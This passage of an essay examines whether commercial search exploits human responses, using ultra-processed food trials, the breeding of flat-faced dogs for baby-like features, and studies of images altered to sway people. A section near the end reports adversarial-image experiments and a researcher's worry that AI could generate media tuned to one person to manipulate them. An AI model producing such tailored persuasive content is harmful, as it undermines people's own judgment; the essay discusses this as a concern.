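The dispute matters a great deal for dietary advice but less for the market argument. A manufacturer can adjust softness, density and salt, and a firm that keeps what sells may arrive at them without knowing why they work. However, the trials compared finished products, and none tested whether people ate more of each successive version of a firm's recipe.

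### Breeding dogs for their faces

Dog breeding can show what happens when someone searches against a person's care. Food can't, because few people care about a frozen pizza for its own sake. Pugs, French bulldogs and English bulldogs are *brachycephalic*, or flat-faced, breeds, and their popularity has risen sharply in Britain and elsewhere.

The ethologist Konrad Lorenz noticed that adults respond tenderly to a large head, round cheeks, big eyes and a high forehead. He called these features of a human baby the *baby schema*. *Flat-Faced or Non-Flat-Faced Cats?* calls this response a well-recognized reason why flat-faced pets are popular.

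Owners' answers fit this explanation. Of the 320 owners of flat-faced dogs in *Italians Can Resist Everything, Except Flat-Faced Dogs!* (2025), 95.3% liked the flat face, 84.4% the large round eyes and 88.8% the resemblance to a human face. Nearly two-thirds liked an appearance that made them feel protective. The breeder's search therefore works on the same response that leads adults to look after a baby.

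Breeding can move a feature much further than choosing among existing dogs can. The standard formula for the change in one generation is

R = h² × S

Here *S* is how far the chosen parents differ from the average of their generation, *h²* is the heritability of the feature, and *R* is how far the average puppy moves in the same direction. Suppose the heritability of face shape is 0.5, and breeders always choose parents whose faces are one standard deviation flatter than average. The average then moves by half a standard deviation each generation, or ten standard deviations after 20 generations. In the starting population, only about one dog in 10^23 would have had a face that flat, and the flattest face among a million candidates would be less than five standard deviations from the average. Real breeds have limited variation and change less steadily, but the example shows how breeders can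 produce dogs that no buyer could have found by looking.

In flat-faced dogs, selection has shortened the muzzle and the bones of the face. The soft tissue inside hasn't shrunk to match, so it crowds the airway. *Great expectations, inconvenient truths, and the paradoxes of the dog-owner relationship* (2019) links this body shape to breathing disorders, eye disease, difficult births, spinal disease and heat stroke. It also cites a median lifespan of 8.6 years for flat-faced breeds and 12.7 for other dogs. Part of that gap may be an artefact, because a breed whose numbers are growing quickly has many young dogs, so its recorded deaths tend to be early. But the paper also cites a 2013 survey in which vets in New Zealand named the bulldog, the pug and the French bulldog as too unhealthy to go on breeding.

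### What the buyers knew

Unlike the toddler who hugs anything furry, 77.5% of the buyers in the Italian survey knew about the breathing disorders before they got their dog, and about as many knew about other health problems in the breed. Yet 81% rated their own dog's health as good or excellent. Some of them presumably had healthy dogs, and others may have come to regard noisy breathing as normal for a pug. We can't tell from the owners' ratings how many were in each group.

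Owners who knew about health didn't necessarily give it much weight. *You could get the best of both breeds* (2026), a British survey, asked owners what had mattered when they chose a dog. All groups wanted a dog that seemed to enjoy love and cuddles. Good health was among the top three factors for owners of crossbred flat-faced dogs and owners of dogs with longer faces, but not for owners of purebred flat-faced dogs.

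Buyers of flat-faced dogs also do fewer checks before buying. According to the review *Acquiring a Pet Dog*, 12% of them saw neither of the puppy's parents, compared with 5% of other buyers. They were also less likely to ask for health records and more likely to buy on their first and only visit to the breeder. This gives breeders less reason to produce healthy puppies, since the buyers who would pay for health choose other dogs.

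Buyers' rich concept of a dog therefore gave no protection in this case, because the breeder selected for what buyers acted on, which was only part of what they knew. Similarly, majority voting ignored most of the information in the mathematical models.

Love for the individual animal didn't correct the search either, and may even have reinforced it. Someone who loves a particular pug is likely to think well of pugs in general. *Come for the looks, stay for the personality?* (2020) studied owners who got the same breed again or recommended it to others. *Why Are You Keeping a Brachycephalic Dog?* (2026), based on interviews, notes that emotional bonds and good experiences often outweigh the health risks owners know about. The owner's attachment begins after the sale, and a satisfied owner who returns for another puppy rewards the breeder for producing the same face.

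After all this selection, the dog has a shorter muzzle and more trouble breathing, but it is still a living, affectionate dog that can suffer. One reason is that a breeder can only choose among puppies that living dogs produce, and so could not select a stuffed toy with bigger eyes. In this respect the breeder is more like the face generator in the Liemond debate than the pixel search that ended in static.

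Governments and courts have started to restrict the search further. Since 2019, Dutch rules have barred breeding from dogs whose muzzle is shorter than about a third of the skull's length. This minimum doesn't change buyers' tastes, but it puts the most extreme dogs out of their reach. In Norway, the Oslo District Court ruled in January 2022 that breeding English bulldogs broke the country's animal welfare law, but an appeal court reversed the decision on bulldogs later that year.

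### Pictures tuned by a machine

Firms and breeders learn what people respond to by selling things, which is slow. A computer may be able to do some of this searching before any person is involved. Gaziv and colleagues showed that a trained network can be used to find changes to pictures that alter how people classify them. *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2023) described experiments with much smaller changes.

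In one experiment, people saw two versions of a picture that didn't show a cat and had to say which looked more like one. The researchers had altered one version to make a group of vision networks classify it as a cat, and the other to make them classify it as something else, such as a truck. Changing each pixel by at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255 shifted people's choices by about 2 to 3% from chance. Larger changes had a stronger effect.

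Over a million such choices, a shift of 2.5 percentage points would give the altered picture about 25,000 extra votes. A seller with enough customers could profit from that even if no single customer noticed it. But these people had to choose between two pictures that were equally wrong, and nothing depended on their answer. A slight shift under those conditions is weak evidence of whether someone would buy a product they didn't want or neglect a child they loved.

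Sohl-Dickstein worries that AI will eventually generate video, sound and text to suit one person's history, and expects to have little resistance to it. The experiment modestly supports this. A separate and larger question is how much stronger the effect becomes when the search can also learn from a person's reactions.

### What resists the search

*Beauty versus the beast* (2025) found that the British public prefers less extreme body shapes in flat-faced dog breeds, which suggests that commercial search doesn't simply drive every response to its extreme. Owners of the most extreme dogs, however, especially like flat faces and short necks. A breeder with a litter of six needs only six buyers, so the market can supply a very extreme dog to a minority while most people find it unattractive. We can therefore infer little from the existence of an extreme product about how it would affect the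 average person.

People also keep some useful responses to food. *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake* (Brunstrom, Schatzker and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the meals from Hall's first trial. On the unprocessed menu, people ate 57% more food by weight but about 330 fewer kilocalories a day, not counting drinks and snacks. They could have filled up on the richer dishes, but they took large helpings of fruit and vegetables. Brunstrom and colleagues suggest that people were trading calories for vitamins and minerals, and call this "nutritional intelligence". That explanation is speculative, but the behaviour is hard to explain if people simply choose the most calorie-dense food available. *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis?*, another analysis of the same trial, also reports that people are sensitive to the calories in energy-rich meals.

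Hall's participants still had these responses after decades of industrial food, but the ultra-processed menu contained less of what triggers them. This is some evidence that a superstimulus can mislead a response without destroying it, and that the response recovers when the ordinary object returns.

Regulators have more trouble than buyers because they need a rule that works for everyone. In December 2026 the US government published a definition of ultra-processed food. Ibrahim (2026), in *RFK Jr. finally defined 'ultra-processed' foods*, reports that a high-fibre cereal and a zero-sugar yogurt could meet the definition, and that meeting it doesn't establish that a food is unhealthy. The definition is another stand-in for health. Firms could look for recipes that escape it and sell just as well, and some of those might be no healthier. Lawyers have instead brought a lawsuit against "hyper-palatable"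 foods. *Are ultra-processed foods too tasty?* (2026) responds that the debate should centre on how food affects the metabolism, which would be a target closer to health.

### Search, abundance and low prices

Even where a market has clearly changed what people do, search may not be the main reason. Econlib (2017) notes that American incomes and calorie intake have risen almost in step since 1970, while work has become less active. People who can afford more food may eat more of it, even if nobody has made the food more appealing. In the Science Media Centre's collection, Gunter Kuhnle of the University of Reading says that the share of income spent on food has roughly halved in 60 years.

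The timing also makes it hard to blame ultra-processed food alone. According to Rutigliani and colleagues, obesity in the United States rose from about 12% of the population in 1980 to almost 35% in 2016, while the processed share of the diet stayed within a few per cent of its 1988 level. Search could still have played a part, because products within the category could have become more tempting while its share stayed the same. The share of processed food therefore can't be used to measure how much searching the industry has done.

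In Hall's first trial, the ingredients for the ultra-processed meals cost about $106 a week, compared with $151 for the unprocessed ones. The participants paid for neither, so low prices can't explain the extra 508 kilocalories. Outside a hospital, the price difference, advertising and convenience would all give people more reason to choose the ultra-processed food. Rutigliani and colleagues count the absence of these pressures as a weakness of the trial, since they are supposedly much of what makes such food a problem.

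Dogs have a similar complication. Pugs and bulldogs already had flat faces before their recent boom in popularity, so a newly exaggerated face is unlikely to have caused it. Fashion, social media and online puppy sales are more plausible reasons for the timing. Selection can explain why their faces are so flat and why people find them appealing, but not why so many more people bought these dogs in the past decade.

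A food company's records could separate these causes better than national statistics. Researchers could serve people successive versions of a product, free and in equal amounts, to see whether each version that sold better also made people eat more. If intake rose from version to version, search would be responsible. If intake stayed flat while sales grew, then price, advertising and availability would be better explanations.
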